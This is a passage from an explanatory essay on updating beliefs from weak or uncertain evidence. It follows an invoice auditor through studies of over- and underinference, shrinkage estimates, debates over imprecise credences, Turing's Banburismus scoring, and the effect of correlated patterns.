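Augenblick and colleagues assume in their model that people notice the evidence, know its direction, estimate its strength without a consistent bias and realise that their estimate is rough. They acknowledge that each of these assumptions can fail.

People may ignore very weak evidence. Participants in the card experiment had to look at a card and then give a probability, so the experiment could hardly show this. An auditor going through a stack of invoices may not notice round amounts at all, and would then infer nothing from them when she should infer a little.

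People also tend to update too little when they are unsure which hypothesis a signal supports. Suppose a supplier answers an auditor's query about an invoice within minutes. An honest firm with good records might do that, and so might a dishonest one with a story ready. Say the quick reply is in fact 1.5 times as likely from a dishonest firm, which is 1.8 decibans of evidence for fraud. If the auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that it is evidence of fraud and a 30% chance that it is equally strong evidence of honesty, and she averages the two, she will update by only 0.7 decibans towards fraud.

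Enke and Graeber (2023) study this kind of pull towards a safe answer in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. They found that people who are unsure which decision is best respond less to objective probabilities and drift towards an intermediate option. Augenblick and colleagues describe Enke and Graeber's model of how people respond to new information as one where doubt about a signal draws people back towards their prior, so on average they underinfer. When people are sure which way a signal points but unsure how strong it is, they are drawn towards a middling update instead. The two accounts disagree about weak signals only if both apply to the same case, and whether the direction is clear usually determines which one applies. Enke and Graeber's experiment with a similar task didn't include signals weak enough to produce overinference.

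In the second card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues used Enke and Graeber's method to ask people how certain they were that their answers were nearly right. People who were less certain seemed to show more of the bias in both directions, but that estimate was only about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

An auditor whose estimates are biased can err in either direction. If a colleague told her that fraudsters favour round numbers, she may overinfer far more than the fitted rule suggests. An auditor who wrongly believes that her rough estimates are exact won't adjust them towards the middle at all. Her overconfidence would remove the bias that this adjustment causes, but her individual judgements would still be noisy.

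### Too many explanations and too many features

Real evidence usually has more than two possible explanations. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023) proposes that people first narrow the possibilities to those the evidence brings to mind, then weigh the evidence imprecisely. A round amount may make the auditor think of invented invoices and forget about fixed monthly fees, deposits and suppliers who round their prices. The model predicts overreaction when there are many possibilities or the signals are noisy, and underreaction when the situation is simple and the signals are precise. The paper reports experiments that support the model. According to Augenblick and colleagues, one of those experiments also reproduced many of the results with cards.

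If Ba and colleagues are right, the card experiments may understate the problem for an auditor, because they offered only two possibilities and described both in full. In a later version of their paper, they add that people overreact to surprising signals.

The strength of a signal can also depend on several features. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) argues that people start from their experience with similar problems and adjust for each feature only as far as they pay attention to it. People who neglect one feature show the usual pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones, but those who neglect several can overreact to both.

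Slides by Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, show how. Participants judged whether a company was good or bad from its monthly profits. When most of each month's profit carries over from the month before, good and bad companies have similar prospects for the next month, so an unusually good month reveals little about which kind of company it is. In a simple version of their setting, the strength of the signal is

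S = (1 − ρ) × ε + (1 − ρ)² / 2

where ρ is the share of profit that carries over, and ε is how far the month's profit exceeds what a good company could expect, in standard deviations.

The researchers estimated that people making these judgements paid no attention to ρ and acted as if it were 0.6. They paid about half the proper attention to ε and otherwise assumed a medium surprise, which we can take to be 1. If ρ is really 0.9, people will perceive the following strengths:

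| Surprise (ε) | True strength | Perceived strength | True ratio | Perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

They overreact to both surprises, and more to the larger one in absolute terms. In the experiment, too, people sometimes overreacted more to the stronger signal. This doesn't contradict the card experiments, where only one feature varied, but it limits how far the fitted rule applies to evidence with several features.

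The auditor may be neglecting the type of supplier. An invoice for exactly £50,000 looks more suspicious than one for £400, but a contractor on a fixed annual fee would bill a round amount whether or not the invoice was honest.

Pointing out a neglected feature helps, but it can weaken people's response to another. When Bastianello and Imas used extra questions and examples to draw people's attention to how much profit carried over, people responded to it better but became less sensitive to the size of the surprise. An auditor who writes down an estimate for each feature doesn't have to keep them all in mind at once.

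### Correcting an update that feels right

An auditor can't reliably correct her judgement by applying the fitted rule in reverse, because she has no way of knowing which rule describes her. Suppose she feels that a pattern has a ratio of 1.27. Dividing its strength by 0.88 and raising the result to the power 1/0.76 gives a corrected ratio of 1.20. The rule from the varied-priors experiment would give 1.12, and the basketball rule would give 1.33.

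The reasoning is also flawed because the rules give the average feeling for each true strength, but she needs the average true strength for a given feeling. Suppose half the patterns she meets are worth 1 deciban and half are worth 5, and she can't tell them apart, so she counts each as 3. She overinfers from the weak patterns and underinfers from the strong ones, but the patterns that feel like 3 decibans do average 3, so shrinking every update would make her less accurate.

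Someone who searches routine records for slight signs of fraud should shrink her updates if her evidence is generally weaker than the evidence that formed her sense of medium strength. This is likely, since someone would usually have noticed strong signs of fraud already. When she can tell which way a pattern points but not how strongly, the update that feels right is probably too large.

A record of past patterns gives her a better default estimate of a new pattern's strength. Suppose she has checked 30 patterns against the files over the years, and the typical ratio was 1.15. She now notices a new one that she is sure points towards fraud, but she has no idea how strongly. If she treats its ratio as 1.8, the point where the error reversed in the first card experiment, an invoice's chance of fraud rises from 10% to 16.7%. If she uses 1.15, it rises to 11.3%. The better her information about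 the new pattern's strength, the further she should move from 1.15.

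## Combining a prior with a pattern of uncertain strength

An auditor who doesn't know exactly how strong a pattern is can still work out a single likelihood ratio for it, called the effective likelihood ratio. She lists the values that the probability of seeing the pattern might have if H is true, and averages them, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. She does the same for H false, then divides the first average by the second.

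Suppose an invoice with a 2% prior probability of fraud arrived at a weekend. In her records, 20% of honest invoices do. She has no such figure for fraudulent ones, but audits at two similar companies found 16% and 28%, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right for hers. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 if the true figure is 16%, which makes the weekend arrival slight evidence of honesty, and 1.4 if it is 28%, which makes it slight evidence of fraud. The average of the two figures is 22%, so the effective ratio is 22/20, or 1.1, and the 2% prior becomes about 2.2%.

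Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such invoices, 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest. At a weekend, 1,960 of the honest ones arrive, along with either 32 or 56 of the fraudulent ones, which averages 44. Fraudulent invoices are therefore 44 of the 2,004 weekend invoices on average, or about 2.2%.

### Why the averaging comes before the division

P(E | H) means the probability of the pattern given H and everything else the auditor knows, and that includes her doubt about the rate. If each rate has a 50% chance of being right, then

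P(E | H) = 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 28% = 22%

Averaging the two ratios also gives 1.1 here, but only because both have the same denominator. Suppose instead that she knows the rate among fraudulent invoices is 22%, and the rate among honest ones is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The possible ratios are 2.2 and 0.73, which average almost 1.5. But the average rate among honest invoices is 20%, so the correct ratio is still 1.1. Averaging ratios overstates the evidence when the rate among honest invoices is uncertain, and that is the rate people most often skip.

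Averaging decibans errs in the other direction. Ratios of 0.8 and 1.4 are about −1 and +1.5 decibans, which average to about +0.25, a ratio of only 1.06.

If she averages the two posteriors, her answer will be slightly too low. From a 2% prior this makes almost no difference, but from 50% the posteriors are 44.4% and 58.3%, which average 51.4%, while the correct answer is 52.4%. The average is too low because a weekend arrival is more likely if the 28% figure is right, so seeing one should make her favour that figure a little.

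If the two audits had found 16% and 24%, the effective ratio would be 1, so she would be right to ignore the weekend arrival until she learned more.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

She could learn more from her own fraud file. If four of its 12 fraudulent invoices arrived at a weekend, the rate in the sample is 33%, which would make the ratio 1.67. But a sample of 12 is small, and 33% is well above what the other companies found. She should therefore settle on a rate between 33% and the 22% she expected, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

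To work out how far to shrink, suppose her opinion before opening the file follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on μ = 22% with a standard deviation of σ = 6 points. (The figures of 16% and 28% are each six points from 22%.) The sample gives an estimate s, equal to the true rate x plus random noise with a standard deviation of τ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible x is proportional to

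exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(s − x)² / 2τ²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so its peak is also its average. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which means that

(x − μ) / σ² = (s − x) / τ²

Solving for x gives

x = w × s + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The weight on the estimate, w, is close to 1 when the noise is small and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. For a sample of n invoices, the variance of the noise is about 0.22 × 0.78 / n, and w works out at n / (n + 48). Her earlier opinion therefore counts for as much as 48 imaginary invoices. In each row of this table, a third of the fraudulent invoices she checks arrived at a weekend:

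| Fraudulent invoices checked | Noise (points) | Weight on the sample | Shrunk rate | Effective ratio | A prior of 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6% | 22.7% | 1.13 | 2.3% |
| 12 | 12 | 20% | 24.3% | 1.21 | 2.4% |
| 48 | 6 | 50% | 27.7% | 1.38 | 2.7% |
| 192 | 3 | 80% | 31.1% | 1.55 | 3.1% |

Counts from very small samples don't follow a bell curve, but an exact calculation for counts gives nearly the same weights. People who judge evidence by feel do something similar when they lean towards a middling strength, but here the centre and the weights come from records.

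### The case against taking estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky argued for this kind of adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell, which he co-founded, recommends charities. He was objecting to donors who roughly estimated how much good each charity did and then gave to the one with the highest estimate. They argued that even very rough estimates could be used this way because they were as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that an unbiased estimate still needs to be combined with a prior.

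His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

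Shrinkage changes the order of the two averages only because they are based on such different numbers of reviews. If all the estimates were equally noisy and had the same prior, they would shrink toward it by the same proportion and stay in the same order.

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people if refused. Measure value in units where the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If somebody estimates that an action is worth X, and the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of X, the weight is 1/(1 + X²) and the adjusted value is

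X / (X² + 1)

After the adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Above 1, larger claims are worth less.

That result depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve gives almost no probability to values 100 standard deviations from the mean. Some quantities vary far more than a bell curve allows, and a few charities may be hundreds of times better than the typical one. If the chance that a claim of size X is true falls more slowly than 1/X, larger claims have higher expected value, and the mugger's argument works again.

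Choosing the centre of the prior raises the reference class problem again. Karnofsky asked whether the estimate for a charity that treats children for worms should start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and noted that nobody has those averages. He thought BeerAdvocate had once added more than ten imaginary reviews, and recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number. He trusted his intuitions about such cases more than the formal model.

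Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) disputes whether Bayesian adjustment cures the optimizer's curse. The curse is that the option that looks best tends to be worse than it looks, because its estimate probably included some good luck. An auditor who searches 20 features and picks the most striking one has the same problem. Shrinking every estimate using the right prior would fully correct her pick, but she has no formula for finding that prior, and the wrong one may correct too much or too little.

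### When more noise should mean less movement

The formula for w assumes bell curves. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves under much weaker assumptions that a noisier estimate should move people less. The prior must be symmetric and log-concave (the logarithm of its curve never bends upwards), and the noise must be symmetric with a single peak. Log-concavity rules out priors with two humps or very long tails, but allows the logistic and double-exponential distributions as well as the normal.

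Vaeth also defines one estimate as noisier than another if the height of its noise curve, divided by the height of the other's, never falls as the error gets larger. He shows that when this condition holds, the noisier estimate always leaves a person's average closer to where it started. When it doesn't hold, the opposite happens for some prior and some result.

The noise itself can have long tails. Vaeth cites a 1973 result by the statistician Dawid that when noise has much longer tails than the prior, people should in effect reject an extreme observation and return to their prior. An auditor who knows that clerks sometimes type an extra zero should treat a reading of 330% this way.

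Long tails or separate humps in the prior are more of a problem, because adding noise can then move the average further from the prior average, as Vaeth (2024) showed in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose eight in ten patterns are worth nothing, one in ten is worth 10 decibans for fraud and one in ten is worth 10 decibans for honesty. A test puts a new pattern at 3 decibans for fraud. If the test's noise has a standard deviation of 1 deciban, the true value is almost certainly 0, because 10 is seven standard deviations away. If the standard deviation is 5, the pattern might be one of the strong ones, and the average rises to about 0.5 decibans for fraud. An auditor who believes that most patterns are worthless and a few are excellent shouldn't assume that a noisier estimate always calls for a smaller update.

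### Whether a range is better than one number

The effective ratio was 1.1 because the auditor gave the two audits equal weight. If she has no good reason for equal weights, or for any others, some philosophers would tell her to keep the whole range from 0.8 to 1.4. Her degree of belief would then be an imprecise credence, which they represent as a set of probabilities.

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against this view, but first illustrates its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks arbitrary, and giving an interval such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", however clever the person judging it.

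Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, argues from an example involving weak evidence. A detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 witnesses, 68 blame Smith, who owned the gun and has a criminal record. But Jones's footprints were at the scene, he has no alibi, and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to him. The detective has no idea which of them did it. He then learns that 69 witnesses blamed Smith, not 68. Schoenfield thinks he can reasonably remain undecided, and calls this being insensitive to mild evidential sweetening.

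A set of probabilities, say from 30% to 70%, can describe his attitude, but no single probability can. If he were exactly 50% sure that Smith did it, one more witness would take him above 50%, and he should then favour Smith, just as someone betting on a coin she thought was fair should favour heads on learning that it lands heads 51% of the time. With the set, the extra witness raises every number slightly but leaves some below 50%, so he is more confident than before that Smith did it without being more confident in Smith's guilt than in Jones's.

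But Schoenfield thinks the evidence itself always supports some exact probability. She thinks people, whose minds are limited, may be unable to find it and shouldn't pretend they have. She came to this view partly because of a puzzle about a variant of the case.

In the variant, a fair coin toss determines which of two cells each suspect goes in, and the detective doesn't know the result. Every probability in his set now gives the prisoner in cell 1 a 50% chance of being guilty, because that prisoner is equally likely to be Smith or Jones. A new witness looks into both cells and blames the prisoner in cell 1. The detective should now think this prisoner slightly more likely to be guilty. But he knows that when he learns tomorrow who is in cell 1, he will again have no idea whether that prisoner is guilty. Normally people should adopt the opinion they know they will have once they are better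 informed. Schoenfield answers that people should defer to opinions that match the evidence, and that the detective's opinion tomorrow will be reasonable for him but won't match the evidence.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that nobody can say how a range of probabilities should guide decisions. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
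|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake for someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that both offers are coming. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so a person with an exact probability will always want at least one of them. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% has probabilities above and below each cut-off. Under the natural rule, she may take or leave each bet, so she may refuse both.

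Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is for the bettor to act as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%. But then she should pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, which is just as arbitrary as the exact probability she was trying to avoid. In a later correction, Elga accepts the philosopher Sarah Moss's example of someone who follows the midpoint rule and still bets in a way that no exact probability could explain.

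Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows her range to 60% to 80%, so that she will then accept bet B. Elga objects that her choices aren't evidence about H. If H is the claim that it will rain today, putting on a raincoat shouldn't make her more confident of rain. Other proposals are that she commit to taking bet B whenever she refuses bet A, or that she judge pairs of choices together. But by the time she considers bet B, its payoffs are the same whether or not she was offered bet A. Elga argues that someone who cares only about money can't have a reason to treat the two situations differently.

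Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, a conclusion Elga thinks is absurd. Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds it acceptable. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* sets out to provide the rule that Elga says is missing. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that handles the two bets, but constructs a more elaborate sequence in which the difficulty returns.

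*Decision making under indeterminacy* describes two options. People can stay undecided and keep track of their choices so that they don't conflict, or they can make up their minds arbitrarily when they have to act. The second option resembles the narrowing that Elga rejected. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield partly defend such narrowing in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, arguing that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise opinion to a precise one, but never the reverse.

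Imprecise credences also face an objection based on accuracy rather than betting. Joyce holds that rational degrees of belief are those that serve accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that he can't combine this view with his imprecise model, because no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities gives people the right incentive to report their real opinions, as the Brier score does for exact ones. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, similarly argues that anyone who bases rationality on accuracy must reject the requirement to be imprecise, and will have trouble even permitting imprecision.

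Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, so it conflicts with Joyce and Levi, who think that even an ideal reasoner should sometimes have a range of probabilities. It conflicts much less with Schoenfield's 2012 view that a range suits people who can't work out what complicated evidence supports. An auditor with many partly relevant records is in that position.

### The weekend invoice under both views

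The standard assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is that a person updates a set of probabilities by updating each one separately. With ratios of 0.8 and 1.4, the auditor's 2% becomes a range from 1.6% to 2.8%. If she weights the two audits equally, the 2% becomes 2.2%.

Suppose a full check costs £25 and saves £1,000 if the invoice is fraudulent, so it is worth doing when the probability of fraud is above 2.5%. If she uses the single estimate of 2.2%, she should skip the check. If she uses the range, she may do either. She then notices that the amount is round, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and, we can assume, is independent of the day the invoice arrived. Her single estimate rises to 2.6%, which makes the check worthwhile. The range rises to between 1.9% and 3.3%, so she may still do either, and the round amount leaves the decision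 open just as the 69th witness did for the detective.

Elga's bets also apply here. A colleague offers her £25 in return for a promise to pay him £1,000 if the invoice proves fraudulent. He then offers to pay her £1,000 if it proves fraudulent, in return for £20. Taking both offers earns her £5 whatever happens. If she puts the probability of fraud at 2.2%, she expects to gain about £3 from the first offer and £2 from the second, so she accepts both. If she uses a range from 1.6% to 2.8%, she may refuse both.

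Oddly, using a range also means that looking at the arrival date makes her opinion vaguer whichever day the invoice arrived. Before she looked, her probability was exactly 2%. If the invoice had arrived on a weekday, the possible ratios would have been 1.05 and 0.9, and her range would have been about 1.8% to 2.1%. With the effective ratio, she would go to 2.2% after a weekend arrival and just under 2% after a weekday one, and these average 2% when weighted by how often each happens.

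The single number therefore works better for deciding about invoices. The range is still worth writing beside it as a reminder that better data on fraudulent invoices could move her estimate in either direction.

### Leaving the number alone

Someone might prefer the simpler rule of leaving a probability unchanged when the evidence would shift it by too little to judge. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a general reason for this in *Change in View* (1986). People have limited memory and time, so they shouldn't clutter their minds with trivial beliefs. An auditor who updated her opinion of every supplier after every invoice would have little time left to check them.

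The rule may also make her more accurate if her only alternative is to judge the invoice again by feel. The weekend arrival's ratio of 1.1 is worth 0.4 decibans, but in the invented test of her consistency, her judgements varied by 1.8 decibans with no new evidence. Judging again would probably add more error than accounting for the weekend arrival would remove. This reason for following the rule doesn't apply if she can multiply 2% by 1.1 on paper, because the calculation adds no noise.

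Ignoring a small shift matters little for a single decision. Suppose a check saves £1,000 if it finds a problem. An auditor who stays at 2% when she should be at 2.2% will make the wrong choice only if the check costs between £20 and £22, and then she loses less than £2 on average. If she makes the same mistake on 10,000 invoices, the total loss can approach £20,000.

*Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) studies rules of this kind mathematically. In the model, a person divides the possible probabilities into regions and picks one representative value in each. After seeing evidence, she finds the region that contains the correct posterior and adopts that region's representative value. In a special case, which Jakobsen calls limited perception, she keeps her prior when the correct posterior is close to it, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule exactly.

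The rule can do more harm if she applies it to each piece of evidence separately than if she applies it to all of it together. Suppose the auditor ignores any shift of less than one percentage point. Ten independent patterns, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, should take her from 2% to about 11%. If she considers them one at a time, each would move her only from 2% to 2.4%, so she ignores every one and stays at 2%. If she considers all the patterns she has seen so far together, the first three would take her to 3.4%, so she updates. Jakobsen proves that, under a mild condition, people who apply their rule to the whole history reach a settled opinion whenever someone using Bayes' rule would. People who apply it to each signal separately may never settle, or may settle on a false opinion.

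One of his examples, put in the auditor's terms, concerns an honest supplier. Four in five of its invoices show a sign four times as likely from an honest firm, and the rest show a sign four times as likely from a dishonest one. An auditor who counts the signs of fraud in full and ignores the signs of honesty will become almost certain that the supplier is dishonest.

Nobody would choose that rule deliberately, but ignoring small shifts in probability can have a similar effect, even though it looks neutral. Suppose 2% of invoices are fraudulent, and a forged stamp appears on 20% of fraudulent invoices and 1% of honest ones. If the auditor finds a forged stamp, she raises her probability of fraud from 2% to 29%. If she finds none, she should lower it to 1.6%, but she keeps it at 2% because the shift is less than half a percentage point. Across a thousand invoices, her probabilities will add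 up to nearly 24, although only 20 invoices are fraudulent.

*Update Yourself Incrementally* (Read the Sequences) makes the general point that a person's prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is. If she counts the rare large shifts in one direction but ignores the common small ones in the other, the average no longer matches her prior. The essay therefore recommends lowering confidence a little for each slight piece of contrary evidence, even when the belief is probably true.

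Doing this for every invoice would bring back the clutter that Harman warned about. The auditor can avoid most of it by working out in advance the updated probability for each result of a routine check. If her form lists 29% for a forged stamp and 1.6% for none, she doesn't have to judge the smaller shift or remember to make it.

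## Adding up many weak patterns

Suppose an auditor puts the probability of fraud at 1%, then finds 26 independent patterns, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Each pattern is too weak for her to feel its effect, but together they should raise her probability to about 54%. The ratios multiply to 1.2^26, or about 114, which turns her prior odds of 1 to 99 into about 114 to 99. In decibans, the patterns add 20.6, and moving from 1% to even odds takes about 20.

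The sum is valid only if the patterns are independent and she found every pattern she looked for. Both conditions matter more as the list grows, because small errors add up just as small pieces of evidence do.

### Banburismus

British codebreakers relied on sums like this for two years of the Second World War. The German navy's Enigma machine had three wheels that turned as the operator typed, so each letter of a message went through a different scrambled alphabet. The three wheels came from a set of eight, which allowed 336 different orders. According to Zabell, the codebreakers' machine, the Bombe, took about 20 minutes to test one order, or 112 hours to test them all. Turing's procedure, Banburismus, identified the right-hand wheel with pencil and paper, which left 42 orders to test.

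Every message came with a three-letter indicator that depended on where the wheels started. If two indicators shared their first two letters, only the right-hand wheel had started in a different position. Its start in one message could be up to 25 places ahead of or behind its start in the other, so there were 50 ways to line up the two messages. Clerks punched each message as holes in a long sheet of paper, slid one sheet over the other against a light, and counted the places where light shone through both. Each was a match, a place where both messages had the same letter.

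At the right alignment, the machine had used the same scrambled alphabet on both letters of each pair. Wherever the two German texts had the same letter, the enciphered texts did too. This happened about once in 17 letters, compared with once in 26 at a wrong alignment. Simpson (2010), in *Bayes at Bletchley Park*, reconstructs the scores that follow:

| | Right alignment | Wrong alignment | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
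|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters match | 1/17 | 1/26 | 1.53 | +1.85 |
| Letters differ | 16/17 | 25/26 | 0.979 | −0.09 |

In Simpson's example, two messages overlap by 32 letters, of which 7 match. The matches add 12.9 decibans and the other 25 letters subtract 2.3. The total of 10.6 decibans multiplies the odds on this alignment by 11.5, from 1:49 to about 1:4.3. The right alignment would produce only about two matches on average and a wrong one about one, so seven is surprising either way and doesn't settle whether this alignment is right.

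A pair of letters that differ provides less than a tenth of a deciban of evidence, far less than the smallest amount Good thought people could perceive. But ignoring all 25 such pairs would have raised the ratio from 11.5 to 19.6. Simpson's own team, which worked on a Japanese naval code, ignored slight negative evidence to save time. However, they chose their thresholds for accepting a result from experience, which could make up for the omission.

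At the right alignment, each letter of overlap adds about 0.02 decibans of evidence on average. Bringing that alignment to even odds would take about 800 letters, but a typical message had about 150. The codebreakers therefore had to get more evidence from each comparison and combine many comparisons.

They got more evidence from each comparison by giving extra credit for runs of matching letters. Turing (2015) pointed out in *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* that matches in neighbouring places aren't independent, because a common word at the same place in both messages makes several letters in a row match. He scored each run as a single item, based on how often runs of that length occur in real text. *Home Waters Enigma* (Clifford, 1943), an American naval officer's account of the work, describes a shortcut in which clerks counted a run of two as three matches, a run of three as five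 and a run of four as eight. Long runs are much rarer at a wrong alignment, so the dependence between matches made this evidence stronger.

The clerks used a table to look up the score for each whole comparison, rounded to the nearest half-deciban. Good had suggested the rounding, which Zabell says halved the time Banburismus took. It worked because they rounded only the total. If they had rounded the score for each pair of letters, every pair that differed would have counted as zero.

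A good alignment showed how far apart two letters were on the right-hand wheel, and the codebreakers joined these distances into chains. The museum curator Tony Sale demonstrates this with 32 messages in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*. One pair of messages put E six places after O, another put W two places after E, and a third put W eight places after O, which agreed with the first two. Only 28 pairs gave a clear result, but they linked ten letters into one chain. Sale then slid the chain along the alphabet. Enigma swapped letters in pairs and never turned a letter into itself, and only one position of the chain fitted both rules. That position identified the wheel.

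Sometimes two complete alphabets passed these checks, and the codebreakers chose between them by adding up the scores from all the comparisons. In Clifford's example, most of the individual scores were single digits, but the totals were +146 half-decibans for one alphabet and −370 for the other. He concluded that the first was 10^25 times as probable as the second. Each comparison appeared on two sheets, so the clerks had to remove the duplicates before adding up the scores.

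The figure of 10^25 is too extreme to take literally, because a clerical error or a garbled message is far more likely than one in 10^25. The codebreakers didn't have to rely on it, since they could test their answer on the Bombe within hours.

### How often good evidence misleads

Even correctly scored evidence can favour a false hypothesis. While planning Banburismus, Turing worked out how often this would happen if the weight of evidence followed a bell curve. Good reports his finding that, under this assumption, if the weight in favour of a true hypothesis has a mean of μ in natural units (the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio), its variance must be 2μ. If the hypothesis is false, the mean is −μ and the variance is the same.

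The proof uses the fact that a weight of w means, by definition, that the evidence is e^w times as probable if the hypothesis is true. If f(w) and g(w) are the curves for a true and a false hypothesis, then

g(w) = e^(−w) × f(w)

Suppose f is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying it by e^(−w) and completing the square gives

g(w) = e^(σ²/2 − μ) × (a bell curve with mean μ − σ² and variance σ²)

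The area under g has to be 1, so the factor in front must be 1, which means σ² = 2μ. The mean of g is then μ − 2μ = −μ.

When the weight of evidence is measured in decibans, its standard deviation is about three times the square root of its mean. An observation that gives an average of one deciban towards the truth has a standard deviation of about three decibans, and it favours the wrong hypothesis about 37% of the time. The total of ten such independent observations has a mean of ten decibans and a standard deviation of 9.3, so it favours the wrong hypothesis about 14% of the time. With twenty observations, this still happens 6% of the time. Good calls the variance "disconcertingly large" in Banburismus and in radar.

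Checking for a pattern can add much less evidence on average than the auditor gets when she finds it. A round amount adds 0.8 decibans for fraud, but 40% of fraudulent invoices don't have one, and its absence subtracts 1.0. Checking a fraudulent invoice for a round amount adds less than 0.09 decibans on average. If all 26 of her patterns are as common as round amounts, only about one fraudulent invoice in 600,000 will have every one of them. She would have to check about 230 patterns like this to gain 20 decibans on a typical fraudulent invoice.

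Turing also noticed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. So if the ratios are right, at most one honest invoice in 100 can reach a combined ratio of 100 for fraud. If 9,900 of 10,000 invoices are honest, that could still mean 99 false alarms.

### When patterns overlap

If you add overlapping patterns as if they were independent, you count some of the evidence twice. Suppose 60% of fraudulent invoices and 50% of honest ones lack an order number, and the same percentages have round amounts. If the two patterns were independent, the ratio for the pair would be 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. But suppose they appear together on 48% of fraudulent invoices and 40% of honest ones, perhaps because small firms tend to do both. The ratio for the pair is then 48/40, or 1.2, which is the same as for a round amount alone, so the missing order number adds nothing.

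The general rule is to calculate each new ratio among cases that already show the earlier patterns:

ratio for both = ratio for E₁ × P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H and E₁)

In this example, 80% of the round-amount invoices lack an order number whether they are fraudulent or honest, so the last factor is 1.

For many patterns at once, the effect is easiest to calculate if each is a measurement that follows a bell curve, such as the number of days between the work and the bill. Suppose all n measurements separate fraudulent from honest invoices equally well, and any two have a correlation of ρ among invoices of the same kind. Adding them up multiplies the gap between the two kinds by n. It also multiplies the variance by n + n(n − 1)ρ. The strength of the evidence depends on the square of the gap divided by the variance, so n correlated measurements are worth

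n² / (n + n(n − 1)ρ) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of measurements is worth more than five independent ones.

To correct a total in decibans, the auditor divides it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If 26 measurements each have a ratio of 1.2 when taken alone, she gets these results:

| Correlation | 26 measurements are worth | Limit for any number | A prior of 1% becomes |
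|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | none | 53.6% |
| 0.02 | 17.3 | 50 | 19.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.6 | 20 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 10 | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 5 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.4% |

Even a correlation of 0.02 reduces the answer from 54% to 19%. The auditor could never detect one that small from her records. She would need about 190 invoices of one kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even a correlation of 0.2, and her fraud file holds 20. Unless she has a good reason to think that the patterns in a long list are independent, she should assume that together they are much weaker evidence than their sum.

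### Averaging instead of adding

People who combine evidence intuitively often make the opposite mistake and underestimate how strong two signals are together. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The two tests are independent among babies with the trait and among babies without it. A baby who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait.

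You get this answer by working out how much each test moved the odds. The prior odds are 1/99. A probability of 70% is odds of 7/3, so test A multiplied the odds by 231. A probability of 20% is odds of 1/4, so test B multiplied them by about 25. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives odds of about 58 to 1.

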